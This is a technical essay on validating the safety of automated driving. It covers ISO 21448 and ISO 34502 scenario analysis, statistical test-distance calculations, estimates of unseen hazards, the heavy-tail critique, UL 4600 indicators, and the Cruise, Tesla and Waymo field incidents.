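Even a very simple formal version of the four areas is instructive. Let *S* be the set of all scenarios, *K* the known ones and *H* the hazardous ones. Area 2 is then the overlap of *K* and *H*, and area 3 is the part of *H* outside *K*. For each scenario *s*, let *p(s)* be the number of encounters per kilometre, *h(s)* the probability of hazardous behaviour in an encounter, and *c(s)* the average harm that follows from it. The expected harm per kilometre is

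*R = Σ p(s) · h(s) · c(s)*,

summed over all scenarios in *S*. Engineers can estimate the terms for known scenarios one by one. They cannot list the terms for unknown scenarios, although statistical tests may put a limit on their sum.

The sum has an advantage over counting scenarios because it does not depend on how finely engineers divide the parameters. If they divide speed into steps of 1 km/h instead of 10 km/h, they get ten times as many scenarios, and if they divide three parameters ten times as finely, they get a thousand times as many. The risk stays the same because each smaller scenario has a correspondingly smaller share of the encounters.

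The sum also includes area 1. Suppose a scenario counts as hazardous only if *h(s)* is above 1 in 100,000. A car that drives a million kilometres covers ten million stretches of 100 metres. If nearly all of them are uneventful, and the car brakes hard without cause on 1 in 100 million uneventful stretches, it does so about 0.1 times per million kilometres. This is the same rate as the table gives for hazardous behaviour caused by ice, although uneventful driving counts as non-hazardous.

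Coverage measures describe how much of the range of scenarios the tests have reached. ISO 21448 requires the test strategy to consider "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". The simplest measure divides each parameter into ranges and counts the combinations that have at least one test. With four ranges of speed, five of distance and three of light, there are 60 combinations, and tests in 54 of them give a coverage of 90%. Engineers can then test the remaining six. But the percentage covers only the chosen parameters, so it could reach 100% even if no test included something those parameters leave out, such as a mirror.

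ISO also wants tests to be representative of the scenarios that can occur. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention a measure of representativeness by de Gelder and colleagues that builds on the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest average amount that the values in one set must shift to match another set. If cars in real traffic cut in at 10, 20 and 30 metres, and the tests use 15, 25 and 35 metres, the distance is 5 metres.

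Representative tests are good for estimating how often something happens but inefficient for finding rare hazards. Among 1,000 representative cases of a car cutting in, a condition that accompanies one case in 10,000 will usually not appear. To find it, engineers have to test unusual values far more often than they occur, and then correct for the oversampling if they want to estimate a rate.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work on automatically generating "unknown-unsafe" scenarios. Such a generator can find dangerous combinations that no engineer would have listed, but what it can vary depends on its design and data. Once engineers have examined a generated scenario, it becomes known and leaves area 3. Counting these scenarios does not reveal how many remain there.

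### ISO 34502 and foreseeable scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, narrows the search. It applies to automated driving on limited-access highways and excludes misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity. Engineers following it start from the range of relevant scenarios and identify "reasonably foreseeable" risk factors, conditions that increase the probability or severity of harm. A scenario with at least one risk factor is "critical". Engineers compile the critical scenarios into a catalogue and derive concrete tests from it.

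The analysis considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. It leaves the limits of particular machine learning algorithms to analyses of the system itself under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The catalogue therefore depends little on how a manufacturer has built its car, so a regulator could use it for many systems. However, it might omit the misread road sign if the cause is a weakness of one particular classifier.

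ISO 34502 also defines "hazardous scenario" in its own way, although it refers to ISO 21448 and appeared only five months later. Under ISO 34502, a scenario is hazardous if harm occurs unless somebody or something other than the automated driving system prevents it. If a car brakes for a road sign on an empty motorway, it behaves hazardously under ISO 21448, but the scenario is not hazardous under ISO 34502, because nobody is there to get hurt. Conversely, a pedestrian may run into the road so late that even perfect braking cannot prevent a collision. The scenario is then hazardous under ISO 34502 if only the pedestrian can prevent the harm by jumping back, even though the car may have behaved as well as possible.

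The search for foreseeable risk factors mainly helps with area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and ISO says that it helps to maximise their coverage. For unknown hazardous scenarios, ISO 34502 suggests varying the properties of known ones, and it has an annex on random testing within set limits. This might find the ice plate on a slippery road once engineers know about ice plates.

Regulators sometimes add a second limit. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Both limits are useful for deciding what a manufacturer is responsible for, because no company can foresee or prevent every crash. They are less suitable for estimating risk, because a crash that nobody could have foreseen injures people just as badly, and area 3 concerns scenarios that nobody has foreseen. Whether a crash counts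 as preventable also depends on who is supposed to prevent it. A car with radar might avoid a collision in fog that no human driver could, while a human driver might recognise a person behind a mirror whom the car would miss.

### Managing the work and measuring the result

ISO called the areas a "mental model" in 2019, and they work well for organising development. If a test engineer discovers a problem with falling ice and places it in area 2, everybody knows that it needs an analysis, a decision about a remedy and a new test. A team that has dealt with every problem it knows of still has to make a separate argument about area 3. Without that area, the team could think it had finished. The boundaries do not have to be exact for this purpose, since two engineers can disagree about whether a pedestrian with a mirror is a new scenario and still agree to test it.

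The areas are much less useful for measuring progress. A manager told to enlarge area 1 could do it by simulating ten million harmless encounters with cars that cut in. Area 2 may grow because the car has become worse or because the team is searching more effectively. If one team finds 40 hazardous scenarios in a month and another finds four, nobody can tell from these figures which car is more dangerous.

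A more informative figure would be how often cars in representative driving still behave hazardously in ways that no known scenario explains. It does not depend on how finely engineers divide their catalogue of scenarios, but estimating it takes a lot of driving if such events are rare.

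## Estimating the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios before release

Test cars driving in ordinary traffic encounter scenarios that nobody has listed. If a manufacturer counts every time such a car behaves hazardously, the count includes events with both known and unknown causes. An upper limit on the total rate of hazardous behaviour is therefore also an upper limit on the rate from unknown scenarios.

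The manufacturer must first turn its acceptance criterion into a validation target, a value used to argue that the system meets the criterion. If the criterion is one injury in a given number of kilometres, the target might be a distance that the test cars must cover without any false emergency braking.

### From accident statistics to a tolerated rate

The 2022 standard lists several ways to justify an acceptance criterion. A new system can be at least as good overall as comparable systems already on the road, prevent more harm than it causes, or carry a risk that is either as low as reasonably practicable or small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Putze and colleagues point out that the standard heavily promotes numerical criteria of this kind but also permits qualitative ones, and that its clauses on evaluating risk never require quantifying it.

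The standard's worked example is false emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that, in the 2022 version, such braking must not be more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Engineers divide the distance that all cars drive in a year by the number of these collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the result is one collision per 2 million kilometres. As a precaution, the standard's annex suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, and it allows for an extra safety factor.

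This comparison is strict in one way, because most false braking does not end in a collision. ISO's 2019 annex estimates how often it does. The emergency brake in its example works between 5 and 80 km/h, slows the car at up to 0.9 g, and must not brake falsely for longer than 340 milliseconds. A simulation places one car behind another at the same speed, draws the gap and the following driver's reaction time at random from known distributions, and records whether the cars collide. Repeating this many times at each speed gives the proportion of false brakings that cause a crash. If this proportion is 5%, a tolerated rate of one collision per 2 million kilometres allows one false braking per 100,000 kilometres.

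The comparison is also lenient, because it allows the brake to cause as many collisions as human drivers do now. If the brake caused that many and prevented only half of the existing collisions, the total would rise by half.

The 2022 annex puts the step from harm to behaviour into a general formula,

*A = R · P(E|B) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)*,

where *A* is the accepted rate of harm and *R* the tolerated rate of the hazardous behaviour *B*. The probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone (*E*), that the people involved then cannot control the situation (*C*), and that the result is severe enough to count (*S*). In the example, another car might be close behind in 25% of false brakings, and its driver might fail to stop in 20% of those cases. If every collision counts, the product is 5%, as before.

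Putze and colleagues found three problems with this formula. It omits some dependencies, such as the effect of the car's behaviour on the severity of a crash. It covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. It also treats the probabilities taken from field data as independent of the system. If an emergency braking system brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, a car may be close behind in 75% of cases instead of 25%, and the same rate of false braking then causes three times as many collisions.

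Their own version adds up the probabilities of every path from a triggering condition to the harm. The sum is an upper limit if all paths to the harm have been identified. Unknown scenarios do not meet this condition. The manufacturer can still use the part of the chain from the hazardous behaviour onward for them, because a test driver can notice false braking without knowing what triggered it.

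### The distance without an incident

Suppose a car brakes falsely at an average rate of *λ* per kilometre, and these events are independent. If we divide a distance *d* into *n* short stretches, the chance of false braking in each is about *λd/n*, so the chance of none over the whole distance is about *(1 − λd/n)ⁿ*. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches *e^(−λd)*.

The manufacturer wants a test that a car at the tolerated rate would rarely pass by luck. For a confidence of *C*, the chance of passing must be at most *1 − C*. Setting *e^(−λd)* equal to *1 − C* gives the required distance:

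*d = −ln(1 − C) / λ*.

Showing with 95% confidence that the event rate is no higher than a tolerated one per 100,000 kilometres requires about 300,000 kilometres without an event, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For a tolerated rate of one per 100 million kilometres, the required distance is about 300 million kilometres.

Both editions of the annex give the same formula. ISO's 2019 text notes that the distance is *1/λ* at 63% confidence. If the tolerated rate is one false braking per 100,000 kilometres, a team reaches this confidence by driving that distance without one, but a car exactly at the tolerated rate would also pass this test 37% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard does not set a minimum confidence.

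The 95% confidence level means that a car at the tolerated rate would pass one test in 20, and a worse car fewer. The probability that a car that has passed is acceptable is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the car was acceptable.

Cars that meet the criterion can also often fail the test. A car with half the tolerated rate has only a 22% chance of covering the 300,000 kilometres without an event, and a car with a tenth of the tolerated rate still fails about one time in four. A manufacturer therefore needs a car much safer than its criterion requires, or a test plan that allows for some events.

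### The cost of one event

If the plan allows up to *k* events, the distance has to be long enough that a car at the tolerated rate would have more than *k* events in 95% of tests. The Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events at a constant average rate, gives these distances:

| Events the plan allows | Distance for one per 100,000 km | Distance for one per 100 million km |
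|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km | 300 million km |
| 1 | 474,000 km | 474 million km |
| 2 | 630,000 km | 630 million km |
| 5 | 1.05 million km | 1.05 billion km |

Allowing one event requires 58% more driving, but it raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92% for a car whose event rate is a tenth of the tolerated rate.

The team has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no events, has one, and then extends the test to 474,000 kilometres, accepting the car if there is no second event. A car at the tolerated rate then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting the test from zero also raises this probability. If a team runs the 300,000-kilometre test up to five times and its repairs do not really improve the car, the car has a 23% chance of passing.

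The standard takes its formula from Littlewood and Wright's *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997), which studies this problem for software. ISO's 2019 annex cites the paper to warn that after an event early in a test, the additional driving needed for the same confidence can be longer than the original distance, so resetting the counter to zero may not be enough.

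A short calculation shows why. Littlewood and Wright used Bayesian statistics, which start with a prior distribution and update it with the test results. The prior describes how plausible each possible rate is before the test. If it treats all rates as equally plausible, a test without events takes the same 300,000 kilometres as before. A test with one event takes 474,000 kilometres in total, no matter when the event happens. The car has to drive another 464,000 kilometres without a second event if the first happens at 10,000 kilometres, but only another 184,000 if it happens at 290,000.

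This calculation assumes that the repaired software is exactly as good as the old software. It overestimates the risk if the repair worked and underestimates it if the repair introduced a new error.

Engineers can also use a sequential test, which they evaluate continuously as the kilometres accumulate. The best-known version compares how well the results fit two event rates, one barely acceptable and one better, and continues until the evidence clearly favours one. Its main advantage is that an event does not force a restart, but it rarely saves distance when no events occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* calculates that, at 99% confidence, it can finish earlier than the failure-free test only if its chance of rejecting a car with the better rate is more than 92%.

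### Driving to Safety

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of calculation to deaths. Its best-known result, as reported in the trade press article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The formula gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

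Kalra and Paddock found that answering some questions would take hundreds of billions of miles of test driving, because measuring a rate precisely or showing a small improvement requires many events. For example, estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive the required distances, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

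An emergency brake avoids this problem because a driver remains in control and most false brakings harm nobody, so the tolerated rate of false braking can be far higher than the tolerated rate of death. If an attentive driver would have caught 99 of 100 errors, moving from level 2 to level 3 makes the required test distance 100 times as long. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on automated driving, suggests that "a similar amount" of test driving is appropriate for level 3 as for level 2. The formula does not support this, though it may be all that manufacturers can afford.

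### Estimating what the test drives have missed

A failure-free test uses only the number of hazardous events. Recordings from test drives contain more information, including how often the cars still encounter something new.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses this information. It divides the number of conditions the cars have met exactly once by the total number of observations. The result estimates the probability that the next observation will be a condition the cars have not met before.

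Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 kilometres and records 10,000 encounters with objects on the road. Engineers sort them into 120 types, of which 15 occur only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will involve a new type is then 15/10,000, or about one in 670. With one encounter every 50 kilometres, the cars should meet a new type about every 33,000 kilometres. If they mishandled one new type in three, these encounters alone would reach a tolerated limit of one hazardous behaviour per 100,000 kilometres.

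If one of the 10,000 encounters is removed at random, the probability that its type does not occur among the other 9,999 is 15/10,000, because 15 encounters were the only ones of their type. The probability that the next encounter on the road is of a new type should be about the same.

Engineers can apply the same idea directly to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a car brakes falsely 12 times in a million kilometres, and engineers trace these events to seven causes, four of which occurred only once. Even if they remove all seven causes without side effects, they should expect about four false brakings per million kilometres from causes that have not yet appeared. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few events. If no cause had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but that would not prove that no other causes exist.

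Engineers can use the method without guessing how many types there are, but the estimate, like the size of area 3, depends on how finely they sort them. With very detailed types, the estimate would approach 100%. It also does not measure how dangerous the new types are. When hazards are spread over a very large number of rare types, new ones keep appearing for a long time.

Hauer and colleagues' method in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019) calculates the probability that a scenario type with a given frequency is still missing from a set of driving data, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. It is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector has to buy to get every picture in a series. For 100 equally common pictures, the collector needs about 519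 packets on average, because the last few pictures take the longest to find.

Some scenario types are rarer than others, and the rarest determine how many scenarios are needed. A type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios has a 5% chance of not appearing among 30,000. The calculation is the same as for the failure-free distance, but with scenarios instead of kilometres. If there are 100 types this rare, it takes about 76,000 scenarios to be 95% confident that every type has appeared.

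These figures depend on an assumption about how rare the rarest relevant type is, which the data cannot confirm. A type that makes up one in 10 million scenarios would almost certainly be missing from the 76,000. More data may not help if the cars never drive where the missing type occurs.

### What the calculations assume

The failure-free distance and the estimates of what is missing rely on similar assumptions. The cars must drive where and when customers will drive, the observations must be independent, the system must stay the same, and somebody must recognise the events. Any of these assumptions can be false without any sign of it in the result.

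ISO's 2019 annex gives an example of a driving profile with 35% of the driving at night and 5% in snow. Suppose a car brakes falsely 20 times per 100,000 kilometres in snow but only 0.2 times in other weather. Customers who do 5% of their driving in snow would experience an average of 1.19 false brakings per 100,000 kilometres, which is above the tolerated rate. The car would have less than a 3% chance of passing a 300,000-kilometre test with the same share of snow, but a 30% chance if only 1% of the test driving were in snow.

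Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that isolated observations of traffic from fixed positions cannot be representative enough and that manufacturers need data from their customers' cars. Such data can help manufacturers plan realistic test routes, but customers with older models may drive differently from those who will use a new automated function.

Independence is hard to achieve because roads do not change much between drives. Suppose there is one misleading sign per 100,000 kilometres of road, and the car brakes for it every time. A team that drives 3,000 laps of the same 100-kilometre route covers 300,000 kilometres, but the route has only about one chance in 1,000 of including such a sign, so the car will almost certainly pass. It would have a 95% chance of failing if the team drove 300,000 kilometres of different roads.

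The system changes often. According to ISO's 2019 annex, the average distance between unintended behaviours is expected to rise as engineers correct errors and to drop again when they add a function. Kilometres driven before the last change are therefore evidence about a different system, and a manufacturer can count them only if it shows that the change did not affect the behaviour in question.

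Observers can also miss hazardous behaviour. False braking is hard to overlook, but a car that follows too closely behind a truck with ice on its roof looks normal until the ice falls. If observers notice only half of all hazardous behaviour, the test has to be twice as long to support the same claim.

In a test car, the safety driver often intervenes before anything happens, and engineers then have to decide whether the car would have handled the situation safely without help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a monitor that can overrule the driving software. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on how they model the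 other road users.

Salako and Muhammad also examined records that show when such a monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that these records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They assume that successive decisions are independent, which they accept is at best approximately true.

### Decomposition

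*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews ten ways to shorten road tests. It finds that none is both fully worked out and widely accepted, and that none can completely replace driving on real roads, though it acknowledges that its assessments are subjective.

Engineers can estimate the rate of a hazardous behaviour by multiplying the rate of a more frequent event that must precede it by the probability that this event leads to the behaviour. For example, an emergency brake brakes falsely only after its software has falsely predicted a collision, and most false predictions disappear before the car reacts. False predictions are therefore more common than false braking, so their rate is quicker to measure. The software registers them whatever their cause, so the method also works for triggers that nobody has identified.

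The saving can be misleading, though. Suppose that the tolerated rate is one false braking per 100,000 kilometres, and that engineers want to show that at most one false prediction in 50 leads to braking. False predictions may then occur once per 2,000 kilometres. Driving only about 7,400 kilometres without a false prediction is enough to show, at 97.5% confidence, that they are no more frequent than this. Each of the two parts needs 97.5% confidence rather than 95% because their chances of error add up to 5%.

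But to show with the same confidence that at most one in 50 false predictions leads to braking, engineers need to record 183 false predictions without any braking. At one per 2,000 kilometres, this takes 366,000 kilometres of driving, more than the test they wanted to shorten. They can avoid this driving by running the new software on recordings from earlier models, but then they have to show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of false predictions as the new car would, and there is no established method for doing so.

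Redundant sensors can reduce testing even more. In the emergency brake that acts only when its camera and radar agree, suppose that each sensor errs independently in one out of 1,000 encounters. Both then err together in one out of a million, and engineers can test each sensor in about 3,000 encounters instead of testing the combination in 3 million. This reduction depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the radar errs in one out of 100 cases in which the camera errs, for example because a metal sign misleads both, the combined error rate is ten times as high. Unknown triggers make independence harder to establish, because nobody can check whether two sensors share a weakness that has not yet appeared.

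Near misses can also be used to estimate risk. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the most extreme measurements in a sample to even more extreme ones, much as hydrologists estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of water levels. Åsljung and colleagues used it to estimate collision rates from how close cars came to colliding. Their estimates agreed with accident statistics and required much less driving than a failure-free test, but they depended on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also works only if dangerous events have milder versions, and there may be none when a detector classifies a sign as a van with high confidence.

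### Evidence from earlier systems

The standard allows a manufacturer to reduce the test distance by using what it already knows, for example from ten years of building emergency brakes. The manufacturer can express this knowledge as a Bayesian prior. If it gives its earlier model's record the same weight as 200,000 kilometres without an event, the new model needs only another 100,000.

The 200,000 figure is hard to justify because even a small software change can alter how a car behaves, and there is no accepted way to convert experience with one system into kilometres for another. The choice of prior matters even without prior knowledge. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice intended to be neutral, reduces the required distance from 300,000 to 192,000 kilometres because it treats low rates as more plausible. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* recommends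 treating all rates as equally plausible until there is a standard method, which means forgoing the reduction in distance.

Salako and Muhammad are among the researchers who instead address this problem with conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require assessors to specify a complete prior. Assessors state only what they can support with evidence, for instance that they are 90% confident that the system meets its engineering target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement leads to the least favourable conclusion, so assessors cannot gain confidence from details they made up. However, it is hard to see what evidence would support the 90% figure for a detector facing unknown scenarios.

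### Simulation

ISO's 2019 annex lets manufacturers replace some road driving with simulated kilometres, in a proportion they specify. Simulation is useful for known scenarios because a computer can simulate millions of kilometres while a test car drives a few hundred. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure for Singapore that extracts scenarios from recorded traffic, varies their parameters with a preference for dangerous values, and simulates the resulting scenarios. Assessors then repeat a selection of them on a test track and on the road.

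To estimate a rate from simulations that oversample dangerous values, engineers have to correct for the oversampling. They can do this with importance sampling, which weights each run by its probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. But if no programmer has included ice on truck roofs, its probability in the test is zero, so no run contains it and weighting can't correct for the omission.

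According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, simulation models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are still not accurate enough to reproduce the complexity of real roads, and small inaccuracies can have large effects on the result. The misread road sign depends on details such as the reflection of low sun from a particular surface, so a simulated camera may recognise the sign every time because the sunlight is modelled too simply.

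Replaying recordings of real drives to new software avoids the need for artificial images. It works well when only the software has changed and the replay has been checked. If the new car's camera is different or in a different position, the old recordings no longer show what it would record. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings for new sensors, but it has not published enough detail for others to check it. Old recordings also gradually become less representative as traffic changes.

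Even a very good simulator may not shorten the road test. Suppose that a car brakes falsely once per 100,000 kilometres, and that a simulator reproduces the causes of 80% of these events. If engineers use it to find and remove all of those causes, the rate falls to a fifth, and the car's chance of passing the 300,000-kilometre test rises from 5% to 55%. But the required distance is still 300,000 kilometres, because the rate from the remaining causes also has to be below one per 100,000 kilometres, and the simulator provides no information about them. To justify a shorter distance, the manufacturer would have to show what share of hazardous behaviour on real roads the simulator reproduces, and for unknown causes it can learn this only by driving.

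## Rare hazards and what is learned after release

Engineers who test a car on the road usually drive until something goes wrong, correct the cause and drive on. How much safer this makes the car depends on how many different hazards contribute to its total rate of hazardous behaviour. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that the real world might contain so many rare surprises that this method fails. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare cases together make up a large share of the total.

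### Ten hazards or a thousand

Suppose two cars each behave hazardously once per 100,000 kilometres on average. The first car has 10 types of hazard and the second has 1,000, all equally common within each car. Each type therefore occurs on average once per million kilometres in the first car and once per 100 million in the second. Each car drives 10 million kilometres, and engineers then perfectly repair every type that has appeared.

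A type with an average rate of *λ* per kilometre stays hidden over a distance *d* with probability *e^(−λd)*, the same expression that gives the chance of passing a failure-free test. For the two cars, this gives:

- 10 types: *λd* = 10, and *e^(−10)* ≈ 0.00005
- 1,000 types: *λd* = 0.1, and *e^(−0.1)* ≈ 0.905

Since all types in a car are equally common, the expected share of types that stay hidden equals the expected share of the original rate that remains. The first car has almost no risk left, while the second still has about 90% of its original rate. Its engineers have repaired about 95 different problems, but the rate has only fallen from one event per 100,000 kilometres to one per 110,000.

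Real hazards are not equally common. For types with different rates *λᵢ*, the expected rate after the repairs is

*Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢd)*.

A third car might get half its rate from 10 common types and half from 1,000 rare ones. The table gives the share of the original rate that remains in each car:

| Distance driven before the repairs | 10 types | 1,000 types | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 37% | 99% | 80% |
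| 10 million km | 0.005% | 90% | 48% |
| 100 million km | Almost 0 | 37% | 30% |
| 1 billion km | Almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.3% |

Early progress is most misleading for the mixed car. Its rate halves over the first 10 million kilometres, but another 10 million would reduce the remaining rate by only about 6%, because the common types are gone.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) made the comparison with larger numbers. Each of his two cars has one unsafe surprise per million miles and drives a billion miles. With 100 types of surprise, each type appears about ten times, and "with luck" the engineers fix them all. With 100,000 types, only 1% appear, and fixing them improves the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

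The two cars in the first example each have about 100 events in 10 million kilometres, but they differ in how often the same problems recur. The first car shows the same 10 problems about 10 times each, while about 90 of the second car's 100 events are of types that occur only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 90% of the second car's event rate therefore comes from types not yet seen. A team can notice such a heavy tail from its own records if it sorts events sensibly by cause.

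The calculation is too pessimistic if one repair can remove several types. Suppose the 1,000 types form 200 families of five, and repairing one member repairs the whole family. After 10 million kilometres, 61% of the rate remains instead of 90%. Koopman recommends generalising from what cars encounter to classes of unusual situations. The calculation also assumes that every repair works and creates no new hazard, which is too optimistic.

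Nobody has shown how heavy the tail is for real cars. Koopman's conclusion depends on a heavy-tailed distribution, but he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides.

### Acceptable risk on the day of release

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen used this argument to criticize ISO 21448 in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They accept that the standard allows for gaps in a specification and for improving the car when new hazards emerge. But they object that it still presumes developers can make specifications complete enough to achieve the absence of unreasonable risk before release. With a heavy tail, this may be impossible, and a substantial risk may remain when customers start using the car.

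The structure of the standard partly addresses them. Clause 12 leads to a recommendation on release, and Clause 13 covers operation, including what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve the problems that appear. ISO says the purpose of all these activities is to "achieve and maintain" SOTIF. To follow the standard, a manufacturer must keep looking for insufficiencies after release.

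A stronger answer is that the absence of unreasonable risk does not require a complete list of hazards. Suppose the acceptance criterion is one hazardous event per 200,000 kilometres, so both cars start at twice the tolerated rate. After the repairs, the manufacturer runs a new test, which requires 600,000 kilometres without a hazardous event to show at 95% confidence that a car meets the criterion. The first car will almost certainly pass, while the second, at one event per 110,000 kilometres, has less than a 0.5% chance. Failing the test keeps the second car off the market even if no one has identified the 905 types that remain. A car with 1,000 unknown hazards and a total rate of one event per 10 million kilometres would probably pass, and should, because its rate is far below the tolerated one.

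Koopman and Widen are therefore right that ISO 21448 expects acceptable risk at release, but "complete-enough specifications" need not mean that engineers have thought of nearly everything. The heavy tail limits what engineers can achieve by repairing individual problems, but they can still measure the total. To halve the rate for the second car, the manufacturer would have to drive about 69 million kilometres and repair some 500 problems, or make a more general change, such as lowering the speed or narrowing the ODD.

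The measured total risk also goes out of date as the software and the roads change. Even when the total is current and acceptable, people may reject the pattern of harm within it. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. They would treat safety as a set of constraints, with a limit on total risk as only one of them. ISO 21448 can accommodate some of this because a manufacturer may set several acceptance criteria, but it can only set a criterion for a pattern that someone has thought of.

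After release, a fleet accumulates kilometres much faster than test cars do. If 3,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day, they cover 10 million kilometres in 17 days. The car with 1,000 types would need 230 million kilometres, a little over a year, to reduce its rate of hazardous events to a tenth of the original. Even if each event were followed by an instant and perfect repair, about 900 hazardous events would have to happen before then, exposing customers and passers-by.

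### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

Koopman and Widen prefer how this period is handled in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles. Koopman helped write UL 4600, so he is not neutral. Under the standard, a manufacturer may expect the risk to be acceptable at release but must recognise that this expectation can be quite uncertain. It must then use safety performance indicators and field feedback to find and reduce the risks it missed.

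A safety performance indicator is a measurement that tests a claim in the safety case. For example, the safety case might claim that the car wrongly drives past a school bus with its stop signals on in at most one in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet meets 2,500 such buses a week, the manufacturer should expect about one violation a month. If the claim were true, the chance of three violations in a single week would be only about 0.2%, so seeing three would give the manufacturer good reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody had been hurt.

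This is more specific than an instruction to monitor the field, and it lets a manufacturer notice a false claim long before accident statistics would show it. But someone has to think of school buses before there can be an indicator for them. Broader indicators, such as how often a car requests assistance or receives a traffic ticket, can catch hazards nobody has named, though they reveal less about the cause. More indicators also mean more false alarms. If each of 500 indicators crossed its threshold by chance in 0.2% of weeks, the manufacturer would get about one false alarm a week.

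UL 4600 also counts more things as a loss than ISO 21448 does, including damage to property and the environment. It highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle instead of judging each hazard separately. Koopman and Widen acknowledge as a weakness that the people writing the safety case define what "safe" means in it.

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 differ less than the criticism suggests. ISO 21448 requires "a sufficient level of confidence" that the acceptance criteria will be met, so it allows for some doubt about safety at release. UL 4600, however, makes that doubt a reason for specific measurements after release. A manufacturer can follow both standards and use UL 4600's indicators to carry out the field observation in Clause 13 of ISO 21448.

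### A pedestrian under a robotaxi, and parked fire engines

In 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Koopman and Widen, the taxi braked hard but struck her. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath.

The first few seconds of the crash were unusual, but anyone designing a driverless car should expect that it will someday hit somebody, and that the person may then be lying beneath it or just in front of it. Cruise nevertheless tried to portray the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen consider it highly problematic to move the car before establishing where the injured person is.

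Pulling over is normally a way to reach a minimal risk condition, so the dangerous act here was a safety measure. A rule that the car must not move after hitting someone until it has located them covers all the ways a person can end up under a car, so engineers do not need to list them. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise never built up a later driverless record that could show whether its fixes worked.

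Tesla's driver assistance system requires a person to watch the road. Its best-known problem in the field was a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, which the US agency NHTSA investigated. Koopman and Widen count at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. A fire engine parked at an accident is an ordinary sight, and Tesla held that the driver should prevent such collisions with stopped vehicles.

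The recall that eventually followed in 2023 concerned a pattern of crashes rather than one reproducible software error. In these crashes, the system did too little to stay within its ODD and too little to keep drivers watching the road. In ISO 21448's terms, the second is a failure to catch foreseeable indirect misuse. The agency was able to act on the pattern without knowing the triggering condition in each crash. Koopman and Widen noted in 2024 that reports of collisions with stopped and crossing vehicles were still accumulating.

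### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to do this, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped for a bus and then drove on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the problem to two parts of the software. One was meant to keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including buses, and had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed the other part, which predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as an obstruction and drove it past the bus to clear the road.

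School buses and the need to make way for a bus were both foreseeable, but Waymo evidently had not foreseen how the new predictions would affect the choice between the two rules. The same cars on the same streets did not show this behaviour before August, so any rate measured with the older release would not have included it.

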